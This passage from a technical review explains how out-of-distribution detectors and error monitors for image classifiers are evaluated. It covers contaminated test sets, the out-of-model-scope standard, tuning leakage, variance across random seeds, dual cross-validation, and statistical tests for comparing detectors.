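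Bitterwolf and colleagues scored two detectors on one vision transformer before and after removing the contaminated images. The scores are the percentage of OOD images each detector missed when it accepted 95% of ID images.

| Detector | Places, full | Places, cleaned | Species, full | Species, cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

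On the full Places sample, the detectors look almost equal. On the cleaned one, they are eight points apart.

The Mahalanobis detector accepted 49.5% of the full Species sample, while a perfect detector would have accepted 54.2%. The percentages imply that the Mahalanobis detector accepted 198 of the 400 images, of which 170 showed known classes and only 28 were real misses. It also flagged 58 images that showed known classes, and the test counted those mistakes as successes. A perfect detector would have flagged only about 11 of them, so the contaminated test would have ranked it below the Mahalanobis detector.

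Contamination can also make a better classifier score worse. One image labelled OOD shows a flying fox, a kind of bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, so its detector did not flag the image, which counted as a miss. ResNet-50, an older network, misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey but with low confidence, so its detector flagged the image and was scored as correct.

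To remove the overlap from their own dataset, Yang and colleagues excluded classes broader or narrower than an ImageNet class, and all living things, which the official hierarchy of classes handles inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by hand and another six checking the images. They left out violas, for example, because people can hardly tell them from violins in a photograph.

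Some cases remain arguable even when the labels are accurate. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect learn to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is a new class by name, but it could reasonably count as another animal.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Guérin and colleagues argue that testers should stop asking whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs and ask whether it detects the model's errors. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs that it gets right:

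scope of f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}

Everything else is *out-of-model-scope* (OMS). Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, made a similar proposal, in which the inputs to reject also depend on the model. Under the OOD standard, an alarm is correct if the input is OOD. Under the OMS standard, it is correct if the model's answer is wrong. There are eight possible cases:

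| Input | Model's answer | Alarm | OOD standard | OMS standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID | right | yes | false positive | false positive |
| ID | right | no | true negative | true negative |
| ID | wrong | yes | false positive | true positive |
| ID | wrong | no | true negative | false negative |
| OOD | right | yes | true positive | false positive |
| OOD | right | no | false negative | true negative |
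| OOD | wrong | yes | true positive | true positive |
| OOD | wrong | no | false negative | false negative |

An alarm can count as correct when the input is OOD or when the model's prediction is wrong. These two standards disagree whenever the model is wrong on an ID input or right on an OOD one. They always agree on inputs from novel classes, because the model can never be right about a class it has no label for. A tester can score the monitor by either standard after counting the inputs in each of the eight combinations of ID or OOD, model right or wrong, and alarm or no alarm.

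The brightness figures show how much a detector's score can depend on whether its alarms are meant to identify OOD images or classifier errors. Suppose a test contains CIFAR-10's 10,000 original test images and the same images at three times the brightness, labelled OOD. The classifier gets 630 of the originals and 4,480 of the bright images wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags all the bright images and none of the originals. As an error detector, it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but only 45% of its alarms are right. If the OOD images were instead 10,000 photographs of new classes, the classifier would get them all wrong, so every alarm would be right, but the detector would still miss the 630 errors on the originals.

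#### An experiment with 27 OOD datasets

Guérin and colleagues tested how often this happens. They used three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers) and made nine OOD datasets for each: three with new classes, three with distortions and three with adversarial attacks. With two networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, this gave 54 test scenarios.

A perfect OOD detector was simulated by using the true ID and OOD labels as its alarms, which were then scored against the networks' errors. Even on the novelty datasets, its median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these tests it missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for distortions and attacks. Precision was 1 for novelty because the networks can't correctly classify images from classes they weren't trained on. It was considerably lower for distortions and attacks because the networks still classified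 many of the altered images correctly.

They then compared six real monitors under both standards. Two used the networks' activations: the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training activations and flags anything outside them. The other four were the maximum softmax probability, a similar score called Energy, and a version of each with ReAct, which clips unusually high activations. For the monitors that needed a threshold, they chose the one with the best balance of precision and recall. Choosing it this way is easier with test labels than in real use.

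The comparisons differed under the two standards. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer under the OMS standard. A tester who wants to catch errors could therefore choose the wrong monitor by comparing them only on OOD detection.

Yang and colleagues found such a reversal and traced its cause. They compared two simple detectors, maximum softmax probability and Max-Logit (which uses the largest raw class score), by AUROC averaged over 13 networks. Max-Logit was slightly better at separating ImageNet from new classes (80.5% against 79.8%), but worse when they also counted misclassified ImageNet images as inputs to flag (84.1% against 86.9%).

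The two detectors ranked the new classes almost identically. Max-Logit's advantage came from rating misclassified ImageNet images as more familiar. That is an improvement if alarms should flag only OOD images, because the misclassified images are ID, but it is a defect in a monitor meant to catch errors.

The standard can also affect how developers build a monitor. They normally fit it to all the training data, including images the model misclassifies. In Guérin and colleagues' experiments, one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Excluding misclassified images when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77 and left its average precision at about 0.68.

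#### Errors are not the same as accidents

The OMS standard treats all errors alike, although mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is worse than confusing two similar speed limits. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes three measures that can account for consequences. *Safety gain* is the danger a monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful work the system loses because of alarms.

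They tried these measures in 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car. The monitor looked good when judged by the object detector's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. It looked worse when judged by what happened to the car. It prevented only half of the accidents, and its availability cost was 0.800 because every alarm stopped the car and ended the drive.

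### Why unfamiliarity can matter when the model is right

A model can be right by luck. If a ten-class classifier answers "ship" to every black frame, and a tester blacks out a test set with equal numbers of each class, the classifier will be right on a tenth of the frames. Under the OMS standard, an alarm on any of those frames is a false positive, even though nobody would want a system to act on the answer. For this reason, Azeem and colleagues call a network's answer to an OOD input unreliable regardless of its confidence.

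*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a broader definition, which counts an input as OOD if the model cannot generalise to it or is not meant to. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* similarly argues that some distorted inputs should be rejected, and that the model should not be trained to handle them. In some uses, the model's errors are not the main concern. Yang and colleagues point out that finding new classes for a model to learn requires a detector of new classes.

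This defence is strongest where nobody has measured the model's accuracy, and weaker for mild, well-tested distortions, where rejecting every unfamiliar input discards many correct answers. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs also does nothing about errors on ID inputs, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept.

### Combining the two views

Dario and colleagues tried to use both views in their 2026 study of aircraft landings. They divide monitors into three types and run them in series:

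1. A monitor of operating conditions checks whether the system is in a situation it was designed for. In this study, it checked the aircraft's position and attitude.
2. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data and ignores the model's response. Theirs used four properties of the image, such as its brightness.
3. An OMS monitor looks for signs of error in the model's activations or outputs. Theirs was a version of Outside-the-Box, fitted only to correct detections.

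By this classification, the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum softmax probability are OMS monitors because they depend on the model. Researchers would have to rename most of the methods they call OOD detectors.

Dario and colleagues scored all three monitors against the runway program's errors. The table gives their results on the unaltered test images. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

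| Monitor | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct answers rejected (availability cost) | Share of rejected images with an error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the program's errors, more than twice as many as any of them alone. But a monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time, because the program gets about 20% of images wrong. The OMS monitor was right clearly more often than that, while the OOD monitor and the monitor of operating conditions were right only slightly more often.

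On distorted images, the OMS monitor caught far fewer errors than the OOD monitor. Across the 15 combinations of corruption and severity, it caught between 6% and 34% of the program's errors. It did worst on the strongest Gaussian noise, where the OOD monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues suggest that distortion disturbs the OMS monitor because the monitor depends on the model's own processing, which is a reason to filter out clearly unfamiliar images before applying it.

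When the distortion is mild, the OOD monitor rejects many images that the program handles correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That reasoning doesn't apply to the unaltered set, where the monitor wrongly rejected 15% of images. They conclude that their monitors still reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

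## Which choices besides the detector change the result?

Two laboratories can agree on which inputs are OOD, test the same detector and still get very different scores. One of them may have tuned the detector on images like those in the test. They may also have trained the detector's classifier from different random starting points, which can change the score more than switching detectors does.

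### Tuning on the test outliers

Most detectors have settings to choose, such as ODIN's temperature or the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour search. It is easiest to try several values on some OOD images and keep the best one. If those images resemble the ones in the test, the score will overstate how well the detector works in real use, where nobody knows what the next unfamiliar input will look like. Zhang and colleagues list several early papers whose detectors were tuned on the test images themselves, including the one that introduced ODIN.

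Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how misleading this can be. Their protocol, OD-test, uses three datasets in each trial:

1. Train the classifier on the ID dataset, for example CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings so that they best separate unused CIFAR-10 images from a second dataset, such as handwritten digits.
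3. Keep those settings, and measure how accurately the detector separates CIFAR-10's test images from a third dataset, such as CIFAR-100.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

Half the images in each test are OOD, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, which gave 308 combinations of three. For comparison, they also ran the usual test, which uses the same OOD dataset for tuning and testing, on all 46 possible pairs.

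The largest difference was for a plain classifier trained to tell the ID dataset from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect in the two-dataset tests, but its accuracy fell to 68% when the test outliers came from a third dataset. It had learned to distinguish digits from CIFAR-10 images, which did not help it detect other unfamiliar images. In general, the easier two-dataset tests raised scores most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers. ODIN was the best method on the larger, more complex images under OD-test, but its average accuracy on them was still below 80%.

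Later benchmarks separate tuning from testing to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues tune detectors for ImageNet on part of the OpenImage-O dataset and use the rest as one of five test sets, so one test set shares a source with the tuning data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) requires that no OOD class appear in both the tuning and the test data. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) comes closest to OD-test. In two of its three settings, it tunes detectors on each OOD dataset in turn and tests them on the others.

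### Which outliers to tune on

The choice of tuning set can change which detector performs best, even if the tuning outliers are nothing like the test data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned five detectors in three ways: on Gaussian noise, on ID images altered with FGSM, and on withheld classes. For the withheld classes, they trained extra classifiers, each without a few randomly chosen classes, and found the detector settings that best separated the missing classes from the rest. They then used those settings with the original classifier.

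The table shows results for a CIFAR-100 classifier, each averaged over the same six OOD datasets. AUROC is a percentage here and in the rest of this section. All the detectors except nearest neighbour reshape the network's activations before computing a score.

| Detector | Settings to tune | Tuned on noise | Tuned on FGSM images | Tuned on withheld classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
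| ASH | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |

PLF came last when Mondal and colleagues tuned it on noise and second when they tuned it on withheld classes. It has seven settings, so it can fit peculiarities of the noise images that no other OOD data share. The nearest-neighbour detector has only one setting, but its average on one ImageNet network still differed between tuning on noise (71.4%) and tuning on withheld classes (82.6%).

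To tune on withheld classes for CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 different splits, with between one and five classes missing.

### Choosing the threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show whether developers would be able to find a good one. Dang and colleagues studied this with 24 monitors (four detectors on two networks for each of three ID datasets) and their nine kinds of OOD data. They counted an alarm as correct if the classifier's answer was wrong. For each kind of OOD data, the target, they chose the threshold on four different tuning sets:

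- ID images only;
- ID images and images of the target kind;
- ID images and the eight other kinds;
- ID images and all nine kinds.

No image appeared in both the tuning and the test set. Dang and colleagues chose thresholds by two measures: F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the g-mean,

g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of the classifier's errors that the monitor rejects, and specificity is the share of its correct answers that the monitor accepts. In 116 of 864 experiments, F1 at first led to a threshold that rejected every test image, so examples from the smaller group were repeated until the two groups were similar in size. The two measures together gave 1,728 results.

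Tuning on ID images and the target kind worked best. Adding the eight other kinds made the results worse. Once those kinds were in the set, including the target made no difference. When the target kind is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ID images alone, with the g-mean. This did better than the best approach with the other eight kinds when they scored the monitors by g-mean, and about equally well when they used F1.

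One of the paper's examples is a Mahalanobis monitor tested on FGSM images, with the threshold chosen by g-mean. This example was picked because its results differed especially widely between tuning sets.

| Tuning set | Errors rejected (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) | AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID images | 90.9 | 68.1 | 84.8 |
| ID images and FGSM | 87.9 | 71.3 | 84.8 |
| ID images and the eight other kinds | 61.3 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

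When the tuning set contained the eight other kinds, the monitor missed 39% of the errors, about three times as many as with FGSM images, although its AUROC was the same. Dang and colleagues think the mixture spread the scores too widely. The mixture included distorted images that looked unfamiliar but that the classifier got right, and attacks that looked ordinary but that it got wrong.

### One generator for training and testing

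Leakage is harder to notice when the outliers are synthetic. Images from one generator may all share small traces, such as a texture or the soft edge where a program has blended an object into a photograph. Even if developers train and test on different images and different classes, both sets can contain the same trace. Developers can also generate as many training images as they like, which gives a detector more examples from which to learn the trace.

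Suppose a detector trained on inserted penguins responds only to the soft edges that insertion leaves. It could get an AUROC of 100% on inserted sheep but do no better than guessing on photographs of real sheep. A milder version of this may explain why the detectors that de Jorge and colleagues trained on their inserted objects did best on test images made by the same procedure.

Simple distortions carry the same risk. Developers train some detectors on ID images with artificial changes that stand in for anomalies. According to *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023), the settings of those changes determine whether such a detector succeeds. If a tester makes the test anomalies with the same code and settings, the test can't show whether the developers' settings would fail on other anomalies.

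Testing on real images avoids the problem. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a diffusion model that gradually replaces the subject of a photograph, such as a panda, with parts of its surroundings, such as bamboo. A detector's score guides each step. The paper uses these images only for training and tests on photographs that other people collected. If the test images must be synthetic, the tester can apply OD-test to generators instead of datasets, for example by training on images with inserted objects and testing on images from a driving simulator.

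### Retraining the same classifier

Most detectors depend on a classifier, and the random seed used to train it affects the result by setting random values such as the network's initial weights. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times and changed only the seed. The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.7%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. They then ran seven detectors on each network, with images of house numbers as the OOD data.

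One further experiment divided the ID images into training and test sets in ten different ways. Another drew 100 different samples of 10,000 house-number images from a pool of 72,000. The table gives the difference between each detector's highest and lowest AUROC in each experiment.

| Detector | Ten seeds | Rank among seven, over the seeds | Ten training splits | 100 samples of OOD images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
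| Nearest neighbour | 50.0 | 1–7 | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| Local outlier factor, Euclidean | 27.8 | 1–4 | 13.9 | 1.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 23.0 | 4–7 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Local outlier factor, cosine | 22.4 | 6–7 | 16.0 | 0.7 |
| Energy | 4.8 | 2–6 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Max-Logit | 4.8 | 1–5 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.3 | 1–3 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

The nearest-neighbour detector was the best of the seven with one seed and the worst with another. A researcher who trained only one network could honestly have published either result. For scale, Szyc and colleagues list eight published comparisons in which the best detector led the second-best by 0.1 to 2.5 points.

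Sampling different house-number images changed the result by at most one point, so adding more test images from the same source can't make up for using only one network.

Some rankings were the same for all ten seeds. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Energy came first, Max-Logit second and the maximum softmax probability third.

### Why the scores vary

Szyc and colleagues explain the instability by noting that a classifier only needs to separate its known classes, and many arrangements of the activations give nearly the same boundaries between them. The nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and local-outlier-factor detectors also depend on where the training data lie and how densely they are packed, which can change from one training run to the next. The 5,000 images per class are also little data for estimating these properties in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, where a covariance matrix has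 about two million distinct entries.

This fits the seed results in the table, where the four detectors that use activations varied by 22 to 50 points and the three that use class scores varied by less than five. It doesn't fit another experiment, in which they trained BERT, a language model, with eight seeds to sort news articles into three topics and used a fourth topic as OOD data. Accuracy was again stable, but the maximum softmax probability detector varied the most, by 35.7 points, while the detectors based on activations varied by 8 to 15.

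So the explanation is probably incomplete. Another possible cause is that ordinary training doesn't control where a network places unfamiliar inputs. Two networks could separate cats from trucks equally well even if one places house numbers among the cats and the other places them far from both classes. This difference would affect both types of detector.

Seeds don't always matter this much. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) reports that the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector had a standard deviation of less than one point across classifiers of dog photographs trained with nine seeds. The training labels had a far larger effect. On unfamiliar breeds, the same detector averaged 75.2% when the classifier had learned the known breeds as separate classes, but 50.4%, close to guessing, when the training labels had merged breeds.

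### Network versions and training recipes

Naming the type of network isn't enough for another laboratory to repeat a test. Szyc and colleagues trained three publicly available versions of a ResNet with about 100 layers. The classifiers' accuracies were 94.5%, 93.6% and 92.9%, but Max-Logit's AUROCs on house numbers were 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1%, in the same order. The best detector also changed. It was nearest neighbour on two versions and the local outlier factor on the other. Some of this variation could be due to chance in training, but Max-Logit varied by less than five points over ten seeds in the other experiment.

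Changing the training images had an even larger effect, although it also affected accuracy. Energy had an AUROC of 93.5% on a network trained with randomly cropped and padded images. On a network trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, its AUROC was 29.1%, far worse than guessing. The networks' accuracies were 94.0% and 89.4%, respectively.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. The category of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC, and the particular combination of network and detector accounted for 21%. The network or the detector alone accounted for far less. Several detectors, including ReAct, did best or nearly best on the network trained with the standard recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers developed these detectors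 on networks trained that way, which would be another form of tuning detectors to the test.

A network's classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well it suits OOD detection. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, then fell slightly as more advanced training recipes raised accuracy further.

Developers also have to decide when to stop training. In Szyc and colleagues' experiments, AUROC on house numbers kept fluctuating after accuracy had levelled off, enough to change the ranking of detectors. Keeping the version of the network with the best test score leaks the test labels into this decision. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines this practice for detectors of unusual graphs, such as networks of linked data. Choosing the stopping point this way raised every detector's average score by at least two points with every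 seed. But for two of the detectors, a stopping point chosen with one seed gave a lower score with another seed than keeping the final version did.

### Repeated training and dual cross-validation

Szyc and colleagues recommend training several networks, reporting a confidence interval instead of a single number, and describing every relevant detail of the experiment. Training several large models takes a lot of compute. The CIFAR-10 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues supplies three trained networks, and *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) averages its results over them.

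Whether three networks are enough depends on the detector. The standard error of an average over n networks is the standard deviation divided by √n. In Szyc and colleagues' seed experiment, the maximum softmax probability had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so three networks would give a standard error of about 0.6. The nearest-neighbour detector had a standard deviation of 14.9, so its standard error would be 8.6 points with three networks and 4.7 with ten. Reducing it to one point would take about 220 networks.

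*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors repeatedly and separates the outliers by class. It adapts cross-validation, in which a tester divides the data into folds and uses each fold once for testing and the other times for training. Ordinary cross-validation would put images of every OOD class in every fold, so a detector that trains on OOD images would already have seen all the test classes.

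DCV-ROOD therefore divides the two kinds of data differently. Suppose a tester uses all 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, 6,000 per class, and treats aeroplanes, cars, cats, dogs and trucks as ID and the other five classes as OOD. With five folds, each fold gets 1,200 images of every ID class, which keeps the classes in proportion. But each OOD class goes entirely into one fold. The five rounds then look like this:

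| Round | OOD classes available for training | OOD class in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | deer, frogs, horses, ships | birds |
| 2 | birds, frogs, horses, ships | deer |
| 3 | birds, deer, horses, ships | frogs |
| 4 | birds, deer, frogs, ships | horses |
| 5 | birds, deer, frogs, horses | ships |

In every round, the classifier trains on 4,800 images of each ID class, and the test set contains the remaining 6,000 ID images and 6,000 OOD images. Detectors that don't train on OOD images can use the same splits, so they can be compared fairly with detectors that do.

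Splits need more care when a dataset groups its classes into broader ones. If "dog" is an ID class, every fold should include every breed, or a detector may flag a dog as OOD just because its breed was missing from training. The tester should also take OOD classes from each broad group, because a test with only mammals as ID data and only birds as OOD data would be too easy.

To check the method, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues compared eight detectors on 11 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with and without OOD images in training. They repeated each experiment 100 times with random splits to get reference results, then ran the full cross-validation ten times. When two detectors differed by a statistically significant amount in the reference results, they also did in an average of 8.0 to 9.9 of the ten runs, depending on the measure and the significance level. When the reference results had no significant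 difference, an average of 0.5 to 2.1 runs still had one. For AUROC at the 5% level, the averages were 9.2 and 0.9. With five folds, each run would train five classifiers per pair of datasets instead of 100.

Training outliers and test OOD data can come from the same dataset even when their classes differ, and the reference results suggest how much this can matter. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with handwritten digits as OOD data, the eight detectors caught 11% to 33% of the digits at a false-positive rate of 5%. After the classifier had also trained on other digits as outliers, they caught 97% to 100%. The test digits were new, but the classifier had learned to treat white handwriting on a black background as OOD. Taking the training outliers from a different dataset, as OD-test does, would remove this advantage.

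## Which statistical methods compare detectors?

When detector A has a higher AUROC than detector B, a tester may want to know whether A is better on this dataset, or whether A would also tend to score higher on other datasets of the same kind. Chance affects the first comparison through the choice of inputs and the second through the choice of datasets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, points out that the sample size for a claim about many datasets is the number of datasets, however many inputs each one contains.

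Most of the tests below produce a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the detectors were equally good. By convention, a difference is significant when p is below 0.05. A difference can be real over many datasets without being significant on any of them. Demšar imagines one algorithm beating another on each of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any single win but not all 1,000, so counting only the significant wins would ignore this evidence.

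### Two detectors on one dataset

Both detectors should score the same inputs. Hard inputs then tend to lower both AUROCs and have less effect on the difference between them. A *paired bootstrap* estimates how much that difference would vary with other inputs from the same sources:

1. Draw ID inputs from the test set at random until there are as many as it contains. Put each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others never. Do the same with the OOD inputs.
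2. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on these inputs and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat these steps, for example 2,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.

If the interval excludes 0, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The method also works for the false-positive rate, MCC or any other measure. If a synthetic test set has several altered copies of each photograph, the tester should draw photographs and keep all the copies of each one together, because the copies are not independent.

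*DeLong's test* replaces the repeated drawing with a formula, but only for AUROC. The tester computes the share of ID inputs that score lower than each OOD input, and the share of OOD inputs that score higher than each ID input. Ties count as half. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC. In the example from the first section, the OOD inputs scored 0.9 and 0.6, and the ID inputs scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares for the OOD inputs are therefore 1 and 2/3, which average 5/6.

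The tester does this for both detectors and subtracts B's share from A's for every input. If these differences have variance v_OOD over the m OOD inputs and v_ID over the n ID inputs, then

z = (AUROC_A − AUROC_B) / √(v_OOD / m + v_ID / n)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When two detectors treat most inputs alike, the variances are small, so even a small gap in AUROC can be significant.

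*McNemar's test* compares alarms at fixed thresholds. It uses only the inputs on which one detector is right and the other wrong. If A alone is right on b inputs and B alone on c, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If, out of 1,000 inputs, A alone is right on 40 and B alone on 20, then χ² is 400/60, or 6.67, and p is about 0.01. The other 940 inputs have no effect. When b + c is small, the tester should instead compute the exact probability of a split at least that uneven, as for fair coin tosses.

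McNemar's test compares two detectors' total errors, so its result depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set. Running it on only the OOD inputs compares detection rates, and running it on only the ID inputs compares false-positive rates.

These three tests treat the detectors and the classifier as fixed. They leave out the effect of retraining, which in Szyc and colleagues' experiments was far larger than the effect of drawing other OOD images. Cross-validation includes retraining, but its training sets overlap, so the results are not independent and an ordinary t-test produces too many false positives. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, describe a common correction:

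t = d / √(s² × (1/n + n_test / n_train))

Here d is the average difference over n results, s is their standard deviation, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. The ordinary t-test has only the 1/n term. In one of their examples, 10 repeats of tenfold cross-validation gave 100 results, with an average difference of 1.94 points and a standard deviation of 1.58. The ordinary test gives t = 12.3, while the corrected test gives t = 3.5. More repeats would shrink 1/n but not the correction, so a tester can't produce a significant result just by repeating the cross-validation.

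### Two detectors over many datasets

The simplest approach is to average each detector's AUROC over all datasets and run a t-test on the differences between detectors. Demšar objects that a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on an easy dataset as on a hard one, and that a single extreme dataset can dominate the average. Demšar also points out that with fewer than about 30 datasets, the test needs normally distributed differences, and there is too little data to confirm that they are.

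Demšar recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which uses the order of the differences but not their exact sizes. The table shows made-up results for two detectors on six datasets.

| Dataset | A's AUROC minus B's (points) | Rank by size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | +4.0 | 5 |
| Blur | +0.5 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | −1.0 | 2 |
| Brightness | +2.0 | 3 |
| Withheld classes | +3.0 | 4 |
| Photographs from another dataset | +6.0 | 6 |

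The ranks of the datasets where A won add up to 19, and the one where B won has rank 2. The test statistic T is the smaller sum, 2. If neither detector were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 64 equally likely sign patterns. In six of them, the smaller sum is 2 or less, so p is 6/64, or 0.09. Replacing +6.0 with +30 would not change this result.

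With more than about 25 datasets, testers can use an approximation for N datasets:

z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is below −1.96.

A *sign test* counts only wins and losses. It is weaker than the Wilcoxon test because it gives a narrow loss the same weight as a heavy one. Demšar compared a decision-tree program with and without tuning, by AUROC on 14 datasets. The tuned version won 10 times, lost twice and tied twice. The Wilcoxon rank sums were 93 and 12, which is clearly significant because the smaller sum only had to be 21 or less. Splitting the ties evenly gives the sign test 11 wins out of 14. This is significant according to Demšar's table of critical values, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057.

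The Wilcoxon test assumes that the distribution of differences is symmetric, and both tests assume independent datasets. Demšar also warns against rounding the scores to one or two decimals before testing, because this creates ties and makes real differences harder to detect.

### Several detectors at once

Comparing every pair among seven detectors takes 21 tests. If all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 66%. This chance is called the *family-wise error rate*, and procedures for comparing several detectors are designed to keep it at 5%.

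The *Friedman test* first checks whether there is any difference among the detectors. The tester ranks the detectors on each dataset, gives tied detectors the average of their places, and computes each detector's mean rank. Adding a third detector, C, to the example could give these ranks:

| Dataset | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blur | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 1 | 2 |
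| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Withheld classes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Photographs from another dataset | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean rank | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

For k detectors on N datasets, with mean ranks R_j, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (sum of the R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4)

If the detectors were equally good, every mean rank would be close to 2 and the statistic close to its minimum of 0. Here the statistic is 6 × (1.78 + 4.00 + 7.11 − 12), or 5.33. The chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.07. Demšar advises using this distribution only with more than ten datasets and more than five detectors, and using exact tables otherwise. The exact p-value here is also about 0.07.

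Demšar prefers a less conservative version by Iman and Davenport:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

For the example, F is 4.0 and p is 0.053, still just short of significance.

If the Friedman test is significant, the *Nemenyi test* can show which detectors differ. Two detectors differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference (CD) apart:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

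The constant q rises with the number of detectors to correct for the larger number of comparisons. At the 5% level, q is 1.960 for two detectors, 2.343 for three, 2.728 for five and 3.164 for ten.

The table compares the example with a larger study that has the same mean ranks on 12 datasets.

| | 6 datasets | 12 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friedman statistic | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| p | about 0.07 | about 0.005 |
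| Critical difference | 1.35 | 0.96 |
| Gap between A and C | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Gap between A and B, and between B and C | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With six datasets, nothing is significant. With 12, A is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from either.

#### Reading a critical difference diagram

Demšar introduced a diagram that shows these results on one line. Each detector sits at its mean rank, with the best on the right, and a bar joins detectors that do not differ significantly. For the 12 datasets, it looks like this:

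```
3                             2                             1
|---------+-------------------+-------------------+---------|
          C                   B                   A
          =====================
                              =====================
```

No bar joins A and C, so their difference is significant. B shares a bar with each of them because the data are insufficient to distinguish it from either, not because it performs the same as both. For the six datasets, one bar would cover all three detectors.

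The Friedman test can be significant even when the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any two methods. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets, and the Friedman test was significant (F = 3.69, with a cutoff of 2.85). The Nemenyi test's critical difference was 1.25 in average rank, but the best and worst versions were only 1.18 apart. The tester can then conclude that the versions differ, but not which ones.

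### When other detectors change the verdict

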